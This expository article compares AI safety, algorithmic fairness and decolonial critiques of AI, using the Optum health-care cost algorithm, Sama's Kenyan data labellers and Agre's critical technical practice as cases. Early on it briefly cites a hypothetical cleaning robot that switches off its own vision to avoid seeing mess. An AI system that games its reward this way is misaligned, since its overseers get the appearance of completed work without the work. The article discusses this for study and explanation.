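# AI safety, algorithmic fairness and justice-oriented critiques of AI

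## What AI safety, algorithmic fairness and justice-oriented critique each study

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank patients for medical care, screen job applicants, and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. Three bodies of research address what goes wrong with these systems. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend or that people cannot control. Algorithmic fairness is research that defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment by automated decisions. Justice-oriented critics judge AI by how it distributes power, benefit and harm, and trace that distribution to history and institutions. Researchers in all three areas sometimes study the same software and disagree about what is wrong with it.

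Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the risk of harm to very many people at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the field an engineering agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They set aside extinction scenarios, which they thought led to needless speculation, and wrote about accidents, in which a system designed for some task produces harmful and unexpected results. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, or chosen the right one but found it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may have learned from poor data. Their running example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing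 no mess, so it switches off its own vision. The remedies are mostly technical: better objectives, better oversight, and systems that detect unfamiliar conditions. Much of this work is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend. Some writers use "safety" only for catastrophic harm.

Fairness research grew out of findings that systems already in use treated groups unequally. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) lists several: advertisers' systems showed ads for highly paid jobs less often to women, searches for distinctively Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up ads for arrest records, and face recognition worked worse on women and Black people. Researchers turned such findings into formal measures of equal treatment, which cannot in general all be satisfied at once. They count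 a measurable gap between groups, or between similar individuals, as a failure, and try to narrow it by changing the data, the model or the decision rule.

Justice-oriented critics such as Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, begin by asking whose values a system serves and which unequal power relations its builders take for granted. They draw on critical theories of race, feminism and law, on science and technology studies, and above all on decolonial theory, whose central term, coloniality, refers to patterns of power that formed under colonialism and outlived it. Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, coined the phrase "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, for automation that deepens discrimination while appearing neutral. In her account, this can happen without a racist programmer, through structural injustice, which is disadvantage that institutions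 produce in their ordinary operation. A system can therefore work exactly as designed and still count as a failure, and the remedy has to extend to the institutions that commission and use it.

Unlike the other terms, "AI ethics" names a research community, whose main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). Its subjects include fairness, accountability (who answers for harm) and transparency (whether the people affected can understand a decision). Only some of its members hold the justice-oriented view, so a statistician who compares error rates and a sociologist who considers the comparison irrelevant can present at the same conference. Justice-oriented critique also has roots outside this community, in decolonial thought and, in Benjamin's case, African American studies. Roytburg and Miller describe AI ethics as asking whose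 interests an objective represents, which fits the justice-oriented critics better than it fits much fairness research. Describing the debate as "ethics against safety" obscures this difference between the critics and fairness researchers.

### The health-care algorithm

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems buy software to rank patients. By industry estimates, these tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom see how such products work, but a large academic hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues one product's inputs, scores and objective, along with patients' medical records.

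The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. It did not use race as an input. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The label, the quantity a model learns to predict, was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, which served as a proxy for medical need.

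At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. In the top 5% of scores, however, the two groups' later costs were close to equal, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

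The researchers express the contrast through calibration. Write R for the risk score and Y for some later outcome. A score is calibrated across the two groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

so that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. With cost as Y, the equation roughly held. With health as Y, it failed. What connects the two results is a gap in spending: among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are.

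To gauge the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually cite this result, but the swap relies on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is not available when a prediction is made. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, and these are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The table shows the composition of each model's top 3% of patients.

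| Label the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made predictions of cost somewhat less accurate. Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, but they barely did. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

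The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered nearly 3.7 million people with commercial insurance, and found the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores. In a joint experiment with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. It had not yet changed the product itself.

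New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, the date of the issue of *Science* that carried the study. UnitedHealth's Optum division sells the software as Impact Pro. The regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, UnitedHealth replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". In a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", because the cost score was only one of several things meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's judgement. According to an article on Massive Science, Optum told the magazine Undark that one health system's incorrect use of the tool was to blame.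 That last defence is hard to reconcile with the company's own replication, which found the gap in scores across the country.

The problem extended beyond one vendor. The news site STAT found it in multiple algorithms at hospitals across the United States, as the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2020) reported. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based models and found no racial bias by the study's definition, though Milliman sells the models it tested. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) turned the study's method into an audit guide for other organisations.

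A federal rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), requires health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Impact Pro's bias came from its label, and race was not an input. The rule would cover a tool built like it only because its inputs included age and sex.

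### A badly specified objective

A safety researcher would recognise this case as an error in the specification, the statement of what the system should do. It used "cost" where the people running the programme wanted "need". Amodei and colleagues describe objectives that do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The cost label is a clear example, since more data would have improved the prediction of cost without helping sick patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validation test would also have missed the error, accepting cost as a reliable, well-measured variable and passing the model.

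The remedy is to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict and then test the real one against it. Under a proposal from Brookings, regulators would do this using only the algorithm's scores, not its code.

The word "wanted" is a problem because a specification is wrong relative to somebody's intention, and here the intentions were mixed. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the programmes exist partly to save money, and UnitedHealth maintained that its model did its job. If a hospital buys the software to cut spending, a cost predictor may be quite well specified for that buyer. Better specification does not settle whether the buyer's goal is acceptable. The case also fits poorly with the expectation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that systems which only output a recommendation typically have limited potential to cause harm, since for most patients this one only prompted a doctor.

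### A disparity between groups

Fairness researchers are concerned that equally sick people had unequal access to care depending on their race. If the cost label had misjudged everyone's needs equally, it would still have been a bad specification, but these researchers would have had little to object to. The natural remedy for the disparity is to compare groups before a hospital uses the tool, and to change the label or the cut-off until the gap in access closes.

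Whether an audit finds the harm depends on which comparison it makes. The algorithm would have passed a test of calibration on cost. A test of demographic parity, which *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines as equal rates of positive predictions across groups, would have been more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so an auditor using that measure would have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The harm appears only when an auditor compares the scores with the patients' health, which requires first deciding what the scores are for.

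Later fairness work has refined these tools. A 2024 reanalysis, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examines how the choice of input variables matters as well as the choice of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for spotting a distorted label using records from only 1,024 patients. However, the method chooses among outcomes already in the records, and these can be distorted too. A count of diagnosed conditions, for example, depends partly on who got to see a doctor, so replacing cost with diagnoses removes much of the distortion but probably not all of it.

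### An unequal health system

Benjamin, in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, praises the study and then quarrels with its language. Black patients do not "cost less", she argues, so much as the health system values them less. Where the researchers mention Black patients' reduced trust in medicine, she answers that the medical industry has not been trustworthy. If institutions valued Black people more, the spending gap would shrink and the same cost model might work similarly for everyone. On this account the label was only the place where an older inequality became visible. Mohamed and colleagues look at who chose the software, and argue that health systems picking vendors put savings ahead of reducing inequity. (They also write that the algorithm rejected Black patients at a higher rate than White patients. That is true of equally sick patients,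 and false of the raw totals.)

Benjamin proposes building tools that examine how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold those institutions to account. The simulation shows that a better label leaves much unchanged. The programme does not grow, so every Black patient the simulation admits takes the place of a White one. The $1,801 gap in spending also remains, for patients inside and outside the programme.

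Her argument goes beyond what the study can establish. Obermeyer and colleagues name two likely causes of the spending gap. One is poverty, which acts through transport, jobs and child care, and the other is discrimination and poor relations with doctors. Their data do not show how much each contributes. A hospital also cannot use the structural account to decide which label to use this year. If it waits for the health system to change, it will keep using the cost model even though its own records could already support a fairer one.

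Obermeyer and colleagues take their results to show that biases of this kind can be fixed. Benjamin worries that fixing the "bias" will draw attention away from the discrimination that made it matter. More generally, justice-oriented critics of fairness research argue that measuring and closing gaps can leave their causes untouched. Justice-oriented critics of AI safety ask who decides what a system is supposed to do and whose harms count as accidents. Safety researchers reply, among other things, that some failures would injure everyone, including the people for whom the critics speak.

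## Coloniality and the decolonial account of AI

Benjamin traced the health-care algorithm's error to racial inequality in American medicine. Decolonial theorists trace such inequalities further back, to European colonial rule, and look at many more countries. Their central concept, coloniality, comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. His best-known statement of it is the essay "Coloniality of Power, Eurocentrism, and Latin America" (2000). Quijano wanted to explain why people of European descent still held much of the wealth and power in Latin America, even though most of the region had been independent since the 1820s.

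In his account, the conquerors of the Americas sorted people into races, ranked the races, and gave each its own kind of work: slavery for Africans, serfdom for Indigenous people, wages for Europeans. The ranking outlasted the empires because ordinary institutions had come to depend on it. Quijano called this surviving arrangement the coloniality of power. As Mohamed and colleagues summarise him, it works through control of four dimensions of social life:

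- authority, meaning the state and its power to compel;
- the economy, meaning labour, land and resources;
- gender and sexuality, including the family;
- knowledge and subjectivity, meaning whose ideas count as knowledge and how people learn to see themselves.

Because this list is so broad, writers apply the same word to very different AI systems. A national biometric database falls under authority, the wages of data workers under the economy, and an airport scanner that repeatedly flags transgender passengers under gender and sexuality. A chatbot that explains poverty only through Western theories falls under knowledge.

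Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias applied the idea to digital data in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that colonisers treated land and labour as free for the taking, and that technology companies now treat daily life the same way. Platforms record people's interactions and turn the records into something they can sell. They call this data colonialism. They compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read to Indigenous people, in a language the listeners did not know, before taking their land. Their theory covers almost anyone with a phone, in London as well as Lagos, so it distinguishes coloniser from colonised much less sharply than Quijano did.

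### Algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed and two colleagues published a decolonial account of AI in 2020. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and the third, Marie-Therese Png, was at Oxford. They identify three features of historical colonialism: seizing territory, exploiting nature and labour, and directly controlling how a society ran. They use the term "coloniality" where they can identify these features in present-day activity. Undoing colonialism therefore has a territorial part, in which the coloniser leaves, and a structural part, in which people change the institutions, languages and habits of thought left behind. The paper deals only with the structural part.

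They then argue that digital spaces resemble territory, since companies can extract value from them and exploit the people in them. The systems built there also rest on older institutions and values that their builders seldom question. Data colonialism mostly concerns the collection of data. "Algorithmic coloniality" extends it to what happens afterwards, when algorithms allocate resources, influence behaviour, create new kinds of work and shift power between countries. They sort the resulting harms into three forms and find them at five "sites", which are cases of structural inequality that they think can be explained historically as continuations of colonialism.

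| Form of harm | Definition | Sites | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic oppression | Automated systems extend the subordination of one social group to another | Decision systems | Hate-speech detectors that label Black and queer vernacular as toxic |
| Algorithmic exploitation | Institutions and industries take unfair advantage of people, often people who are already marginalised | Ghost work (hidden data labelling); beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica's trials of election tools in Nigeria and Kenya |
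| Algorithmic dispossession | Policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a minority | National policy and AI governance; international development | Aid projects that treat technology as the cure for complex social problems |

Predictive policing is one example of how oppression works. Police records show where officers patrolled and whom they arrested, which is not the same as where crime took place. In 2016, William Isaac, who co-wrote the paper, and the statistician Kristian Lum ran a commercial policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Officers sent to those streets would make more arrests there, and those arrests would enter the data used for the next predictions.

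The paper's clearest case of dispossession is the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows presented at the 2019 G20 summit. India, Indonesia and South Africa were among the countries that refused to sign it because they did not see their interests in it. Although these countries were free to refuse, Mohamed and colleagues worry that the countries which write the rules first will still set the terms for everyone else. They describe this relationship using the distinction between metropole and periphery. A metropole is a centre that holds power and sets norms, and its peripheries depend on it while contesting its authority. The distinction comes from studies of empire and from dependency theory, which explains the poverty of some countries by their subordinate place in an economy that colonialism shaped. Mohamed and colleagues apply it to companies as well as states, with technology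 corporations as metropoles and the public as the periphery.

Beta-testing, the trial of early software on real users, becomes exploitative when a company chooses a country because its protections are weak. This is usually called "ethics dumping". According to "Decolonial AI", Cambridge Analytica chose Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election for beta-testing partly because data-protection law was weaker there than in Britain, where the company was based. "Decolonial AI" asks why the company's conduct became an international scandal only after it affected Western democracies.

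They conclude that an account of power in AI is incomplete without colonial history, and that developers who know this history can foresee harms earlier. Their practical proposals centre on a "critical technical practice", in which engineers examine their own assumptions as they work.

### The Kenyan data labellers

Ghost work is the best publicly documented of the five sites, largely because of one company in Nairobi. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on text scraped from the internet and readily produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. To make its successor ChatGPT fit for public release, OpenAI built a second model to detect such text, which required examples that people had read and labelled. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for *Time*, Perrigo (2023) described the people who did this work. He drew on hundreds of pages of internal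 documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four anonymous workers.

From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco firm that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. Some described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. About three dozen workers in Nairobi, split into three teams, labelled passages containing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The contracts were worth about $200,000.

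OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the labelling. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were junior labellers with a basic salary of around $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed the figures. It put take-home pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour, declined to say which jobs reached the top of that range, and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and supervisors.

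Three of the four workers interviewed said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them well over 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70. All four said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful because they were under pressure to keep working, while Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Four interviews are too few to establish how common the trauma was among three dozen people. The evidence on pay is much firmer because it includes payslips and contracts.

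In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI eight months early, citing the request for illegal content. Employees told Perrigo that managers had given them a different reason, which was that *Time* had just published an exposé of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid tasks without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. When managers explained that they wanted to spare staff such material, one employee recalled, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

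Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023, cutting about 200 jobs, and turned to labelling images and video. A group of 185 former Facebook moderators, none of whom had worked on ChatGPT, sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner. They allege illegal dismissal and blacklisting and seek $1.6 billion, according to News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless*. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, but Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could.

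In 2026 Swedish newspapers and the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported that Sama's staff were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The workers had seen bathroom visits, sex and bank cards, and some of the people filmed did not know they were being recorded, according to the AI Incident Database. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner confirmed on 31 March that it had opened an inquiry on its own initiative, as reported in HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026).

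Meta ended its contract with Sama, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 people notice of redundancy. In TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026), Sama described the change as a normal evolution of client programmes and said it had tried to persuade Meta to save the jobs. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek report based on the *Guardian*'s coverage. The Oversight Lab, which supports the workers, said they had six days' warning. Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama worker, told reporters that the large technology companies hold the power while the risk is passed down to the workers with the least protection.

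In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down and selling its assets.

### Colonial continuity or similar pattern

One can object to the conditions Sama's labellers worked under without appealing to history, because low pay for distressing work would be wrong even in a country that no empire had ever ruled. This leaves open what the word "colonial" adds to the objection.

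The decolonial account also treats background conditions as things that need explaining. An economist might take Nairobi's wages and Kenya's labour protections as given, and judge $1.32 an hour against the local minimum wage. Mohamed and colleagues ask how colonial history shaped labour law and its enforcement, and why companies can so easily move work to places where both are weak. They concede that such work also brings income and flexibility. The labellers who protested at losing it presumably valued these benefits.

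If the inequality is older than any one company or model, as the historical claim holds, then repairing one system should leave the pattern in place. Sama's record is consistent with this. The firm stopped moderating Facebook posts in 2023, and three years later other workers in the same city were watching intimate video for the same client. But the same outcome would be expected if companies were simply seeking cheap labour. The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* attributes the growth of African outsourcing to companies' search for lower costs, without mentioning empire.

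Resemblance alone cannot separate the two explanations. A researcher could trace a particular institution from colonial rule to the present system. She could also compare places that are alike today in income, language and internet access but had different colonial histories, to see whether their data workers fare differently.

Kenya's biometric identity scheme, Huduma Namba, is on the paper's list of troubling decision systems, and its link to colonial rule can be traced step by step. British officials made African men carry the *kipande*, a registration document with fingerprints and a record of employment, to control their labour. In 2018 Kenya's parliament created the database behind Huduma Namba by amending a registration law passed under British rule in 1947. This history does not show that the modern scheme does the same harm.

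Mohamed and colleagues cite the economists Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego (2012), who found that within countries of the Americas, regions where colonisers had relied on heavily exploited labour are poorer today than regions where they had not. Because the compared regions share a national government, this is good evidence that colonial practices can have effects centuries later, though it is not direct evidence about data work.

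The paper's own evidence on ghost work, that many ghost workers live in formerly colonised places, is thinner. Most of the world's poor live in such places too, so a company looking only for low wages would end up there anyway. Language is a more promising link. Perrigo reports that Sama hired in Kenya, Uganda and India, all once under British rule. Labelling English text requires people who read English. If language connects empire to data work, a testable consequence is that image labelling, which needs less English, should spread more widely than text labelling.

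The paper's account of experiments on African Americans has a similar gap. It traces one continuous history from 19th-century gynaecology through the Tuskegee syphilis study to predictive policing in New Orleans, where the data firm Palantir worked with the police without public approval. The cases share a victimised group and an absence of consent, but "continuity" should also mean that something passed from one case to the next, and it is less clear what did.

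For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot story openings with twelve South African names between September 2025 and February 2026. They also asked the chatbots four questions about development. The story for "Nompilo Tshuma", the name of one of the researchers, was about a character in a poor area whose family had made sacrifices for her. The story for "Schalk", an Afrikaner man's name, was about a student with a plan and a bursary. When the chatbots explained the world economy, they left out explanations proposed by scholars from the Global South.

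McKenna and Tshuma say that this happens because the models reproduce the statistical patterns of text that comes mostly from the Global North, not because they malfunction. They call the result "a continuation, by probabilistic means, of a long history of epistemic marginalisation". They draw on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who describes a division of labour in which African scholars gather raw data and Europeans and Americans turn it into theory. In their view, a language model repeats this by taking in African names and experiences and interpreting them through imported ideas of ambition and progress.

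The study is small, as its authors stress. Its 112 prompts provide roughly one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and chatbots write a different story each time, even when given the same prompt. Its proposed mechanism, an unbalanced body of training text, is plausible and does not require a colonial premise. The study uses that premise to explain why the text is unbalanced, which the experiment does not test.

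### Objections and replies

Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that talk of metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to crude pairs such as "West and the rest", and can tempt writers to speak for the oppressed. Their own examples illustrate the danger. India's Aadhaar identity system and Singapore's plans for facial recognition are projects of formerly colonised states directed at their own residents. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whom they quote, expects poor countries to become dependents of either the United States or China, and China is not part of the West. At Sama, by the company's account, the warning about illegal images came from the East African team.

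The paper's answer is to combine the metropole-periphery model with other methods, such as Edward Said's "contrapuntal" reading, which sets the coloniser's account beside that of the colonised. This improves description but makes the model less useful for foresight, because if the same actor can be metropole in one relationship and periphery in another, the labels no longer predict who will be harmed.

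In "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous people. They object when educators speak of decolonising a curriculum, because the word lets settlers feel that they have made amends while they keep the land. The same objection can be made to "decolonial AI", especially when employees of a large technology company propose it. Mohamed and colleagues can reply that they distinguish territorial from structural decolonisation and claim to address only the structural kind. This shows that they have not confused the two, but it does not answer the worry that structural decolonisation, which is easier, will replace the return of land.

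How much this matters depends on the place. Tuck and Yang write mainly about settler countries like the United States, where the colonisers never left. Their argument applies directly to the paper's cases involving the Māori of New Zealand. Kenya became independent in 1963, and what remains there is mostly the structural question, although disputes continue over land that settlers took.

Another objection is that data extraction lacks what made colonialism so terrible. British rule in Kenya involved evictions from farmland and, in the 1950s, detention camps, whereas Sama's labellers signed contracts. Copying people's data also leaves them with the data, while an evicted family loses its farm. Couldry and Mejias accept that the methods and degree of violence differ, but say that both serve the same underlying function of taking resources for profit. This criterion is too broad, because plenty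 of ordinary commerce takes resources cheaply and profits from them, and calling all of it colonial would make the word meaningless.

A better reply for Mohamed and colleagues is that coloniality is by definition what remains after conquest ends, so the absence of soldiers is no evidence against it. But their case would then rest entirely on showing that what they describe descends from colonial rule, which is where their evidence is weakest.

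The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò attacks the wider decolonial project in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He supports decolonisation in the sense of self-government but rejects the demand that Africans give up every idea or institution with a colonial past. He argues that this demand treats modern ideas as Europe's property and explains everything that has happened since colonialism as its result, which leaves Africans' own choices out of their history. He also criticises the novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who called for African languages to replace English as the medium of teaching. Mohamed and colleagues cite Ngũgĩ as an example of the "decentring" view of decolonisation.

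But they also present two other views. The "additive-inclusive" view is to keep existing knowledge and make room for alternatives, and the "engagement" view is to examine science from the standpoint of people at its margins. Táíwò's argument against rejecting inherited ideas does little to weaken either. The authors also give colonised people an active part by proposing "reverse tutelage", in which the centre learns from the periphery. Táíwò's complaint about explanation is harder to answer. An account of Sama that runs from the British Empire to OpenAI's contract leaves out Kenya's governments since 1963 and whatever they did or failed to do about labour protection.

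The moderators' lawsuit gives Táíwò some support. Kenya's courts and common law are British in origin, and Kenyan workers used them to win the right to sue an American company in their own country. It is unclear whether they will collect any money, because Sama is in liquidation, which may leave Meta as the only defendant able to pay.

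## Critical technical practice and its five components

Mohamed and colleagues took the practical side of their proposal from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Agre received his PhD from MIT in 1988, spent several years trying to reform AI research, and then left the field and became a social scientist. His essay "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997), which hardly discusses colonialism, describes why he found AI so hard to change. He thought AI researchers had a mistaken picture of how people act, and that their technical vocabulary kept them from noticing the mistake.

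### What the word "plan" hid

When Agre was a student, AI researchers commonly explained intelligent behaviour as planning. A planning program holds a model of its surroundings, works out steps that should reach a goal, and carries them out. In this narrow technical sense, a plan was a data structure, much like a computer program, that a machine builds and executes. But researchers also used the word for any orderly human behaviour. Agre found both meanings in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They defined a plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that controls the order of its operations, but never said what counted as a process.

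The double meaning protected the theory from criticism. If someone objected that people do not get through a morning by executing stored instructions, planning researchers heard the absurd claim that mornings have no order at all. If someone wrote a program that worked differently, these researchers could say that it too was following a plan. Agre thought they moved between the meanings without noticing, not that they were being dishonest.

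They also tended to confuse a description of a thing with the thing itself. Early AI programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, where the description contains everything that could affect the outcome. A description of a kitchen leaves some of those things out, but a researcher who worked only on puzzles had little reason to notice the difference.

Agre first ran into these assumptions when he could not find a thesis topic. His ideas about how a machine might learn concepts all led back to the same mathematical structure, which others had already worked out. So he began filling notebooks with detailed accounts of his own chores. When some cutlery slid towards the waste disposal while he was washing up, he recorded it as a "hassle", and soon he noticed hassles everywhere. After a couple of years, the theory of planning no longer seemed to describe his own life.

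Agre looked for better words in philosophy and sociology, but at first he could read these books only as badly written specifications for a machine. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, stresses Agre's debt to Martin Heidegger, who distinguished a tool in use, such as a hammer while someone is hammering, from the same tool when someone inspects it. Agre wanted AI to start from tools in use and routine dealings with familiar things.

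### RA and Pengi

Agre and a fellow student, David Chapman, turned these ideas into software. Agre's program RA moved blocks around a simulated table, working out at each moment what to do next instead of making a plan. Chapman's program Pengi played a video game in the same improvised way, with a more realistic model of vision.

Both programs worked, and the paper on Pengi was widely cited. But a few years later, Agre saw that he and Chapman had rebuilt part of what they meant to replace. Both programs viewed their worlds from above, as if from infinitely far away. RA's blocks had their names written on them, so the program never had to work out which block was which. Pengi had no such help, and it also had no body or particular location, so anything on the screen might matter at any time, and it could keep track of an object only by following it continuously. Agre concluded that this difficulty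 came from an assumption he had not known he was making, and that better programming would not have removed it.

He had wanted to start from scratch, but this convinced him that nobody could. A researcher has to notice the assumptions, which range from metaphors to the conventions for writing papers, and then turn a new intuition into a new technique. Colleagues will probably describe that technique in the old vocabulary and dismiss it as nothing new. And because any useful system needs many techniques, she will have to borrow standard ones for the rest, which pull the design back towards the old ideas.

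What remained was a slower cycle of building and criticism. Agre never set it out as a procedure, but a practitioner could follow it roughly like this:

1. Take a central term of the project and write its everyday meaning next to what the software actually computes.
2. Record real episodes of the activity in detail, small troubles included, and see what the formal definition leaves out.
3. Find out where the definition came from, reading history, philosophy or social science on its own terms.
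4. Predict what should go wrong in the system if the assumption is mistaken.
5. Build the system and look for that failure. If it does not appear, check whether the notation, the wording or the design of the test is hiding it.
6. Revise the concept as well as the code, and start again.

The fourth and fifth steps separate this practice from commentary, because the critic makes a prediction that may be wrong. The first step can be difficult because many teams would have no list of assumptions to start from. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 machine-learning practitioners, who recorded their assumptions only vaguely.

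### Joining the method to decolonial theory

Agre called computing "a kind of imperialism" because its practitioners try to remake every other activity in its image. He was writing about disciplines, but Mohamed and colleagues are also writing about countries and peoples. They keep his position between building systems and criticising them, but the hidden assumptions they look for concern power, such as whose knowledge went into a system. They also want this questioning to continue throughout the work, unlike an impact assessment, which is usually a secondary task.

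The change creates a difficulty that Agre did not have. He relied on technical impasses to reveal problems, and Pengi's developers could see when the program ran into trouble. The health-care algorithm ran into no such trouble, and the harm fell on patients who never saw their scores. An engineer who waits for an impasse will miss harms of this kind, so Mohamed and colleagues need other sources of warning. They propose colonial history and the people the system affects.

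They also widen the practice beyond research, to include organising, testing, policy and activism. Its five components are:

- fairness, where researchers ask whom a definition of fairness protects, as well as whether a classifier meets it;
- safety, where they ask whose values a system should align with and who has the power to state them;
- diversity, where organisations bring in people with different experience in order to confront cultural assumptions, and not only to build more effective teams;
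- policy, where developing countries encourage local AI and protect their people from exploitative data practices, while the international bodies that help them examine their own position;
- resistance, where people use AI itself to expose bias and find where redress is due.

Safety is on the list because of specification, the problem of closing the gap between what people want a system to do and what its behaviour shows it is doing. Mohamed and colleagues accept that this problem is real, but researchers cannot compare the two until somebody has decided what "people" want. Agre looked for assumptions of this sort, which technical work rests on and never examines. Mohamed and colleagues also object that the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of ethical guidelines for AI, did not distinguish technical safety (whether a system behaves as specified) from social safety (whether people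 are safe from the way others build and use it). They want researchers to discuss the two together.

So they treat safety research as worth reforming, though some later critics would disagree. But they give it only one paragraph and don't name any safety technique that an engineer would have to change.

Their second tactic is reverse tutelage between centre and periphery, which they would pursue through dialogue, documentation and design. Dialogue means conversation between cultures in which no side's ethics counts as universal from the start. Documentation includes "datasheets" and "model cards", short published statements of what a dataset contains or where a model works badly. In one case they cite, users exposed faults in a system that scored comments for toxicity, and its developers documented improvements in later releases. Design includes methods such as citizens' juries and joint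 development with the community concerned. Mohamed and colleagues admit that the inventors of these methods may not have had critical theory in mind.

The third tactic is to build political communities that can contest a system or reverse its introduction. Mohamed and colleagues cite existing groups such as Data for Black Lives, Queer in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation. They want developers to replace benevolence towards users with solidarity, and they borrow the idea of political friendship from writers on anticolonial history. This is the least technical of their proposals and, unlike the other two tactics, it addresses what happens if a company listens to criticism but does nothing.

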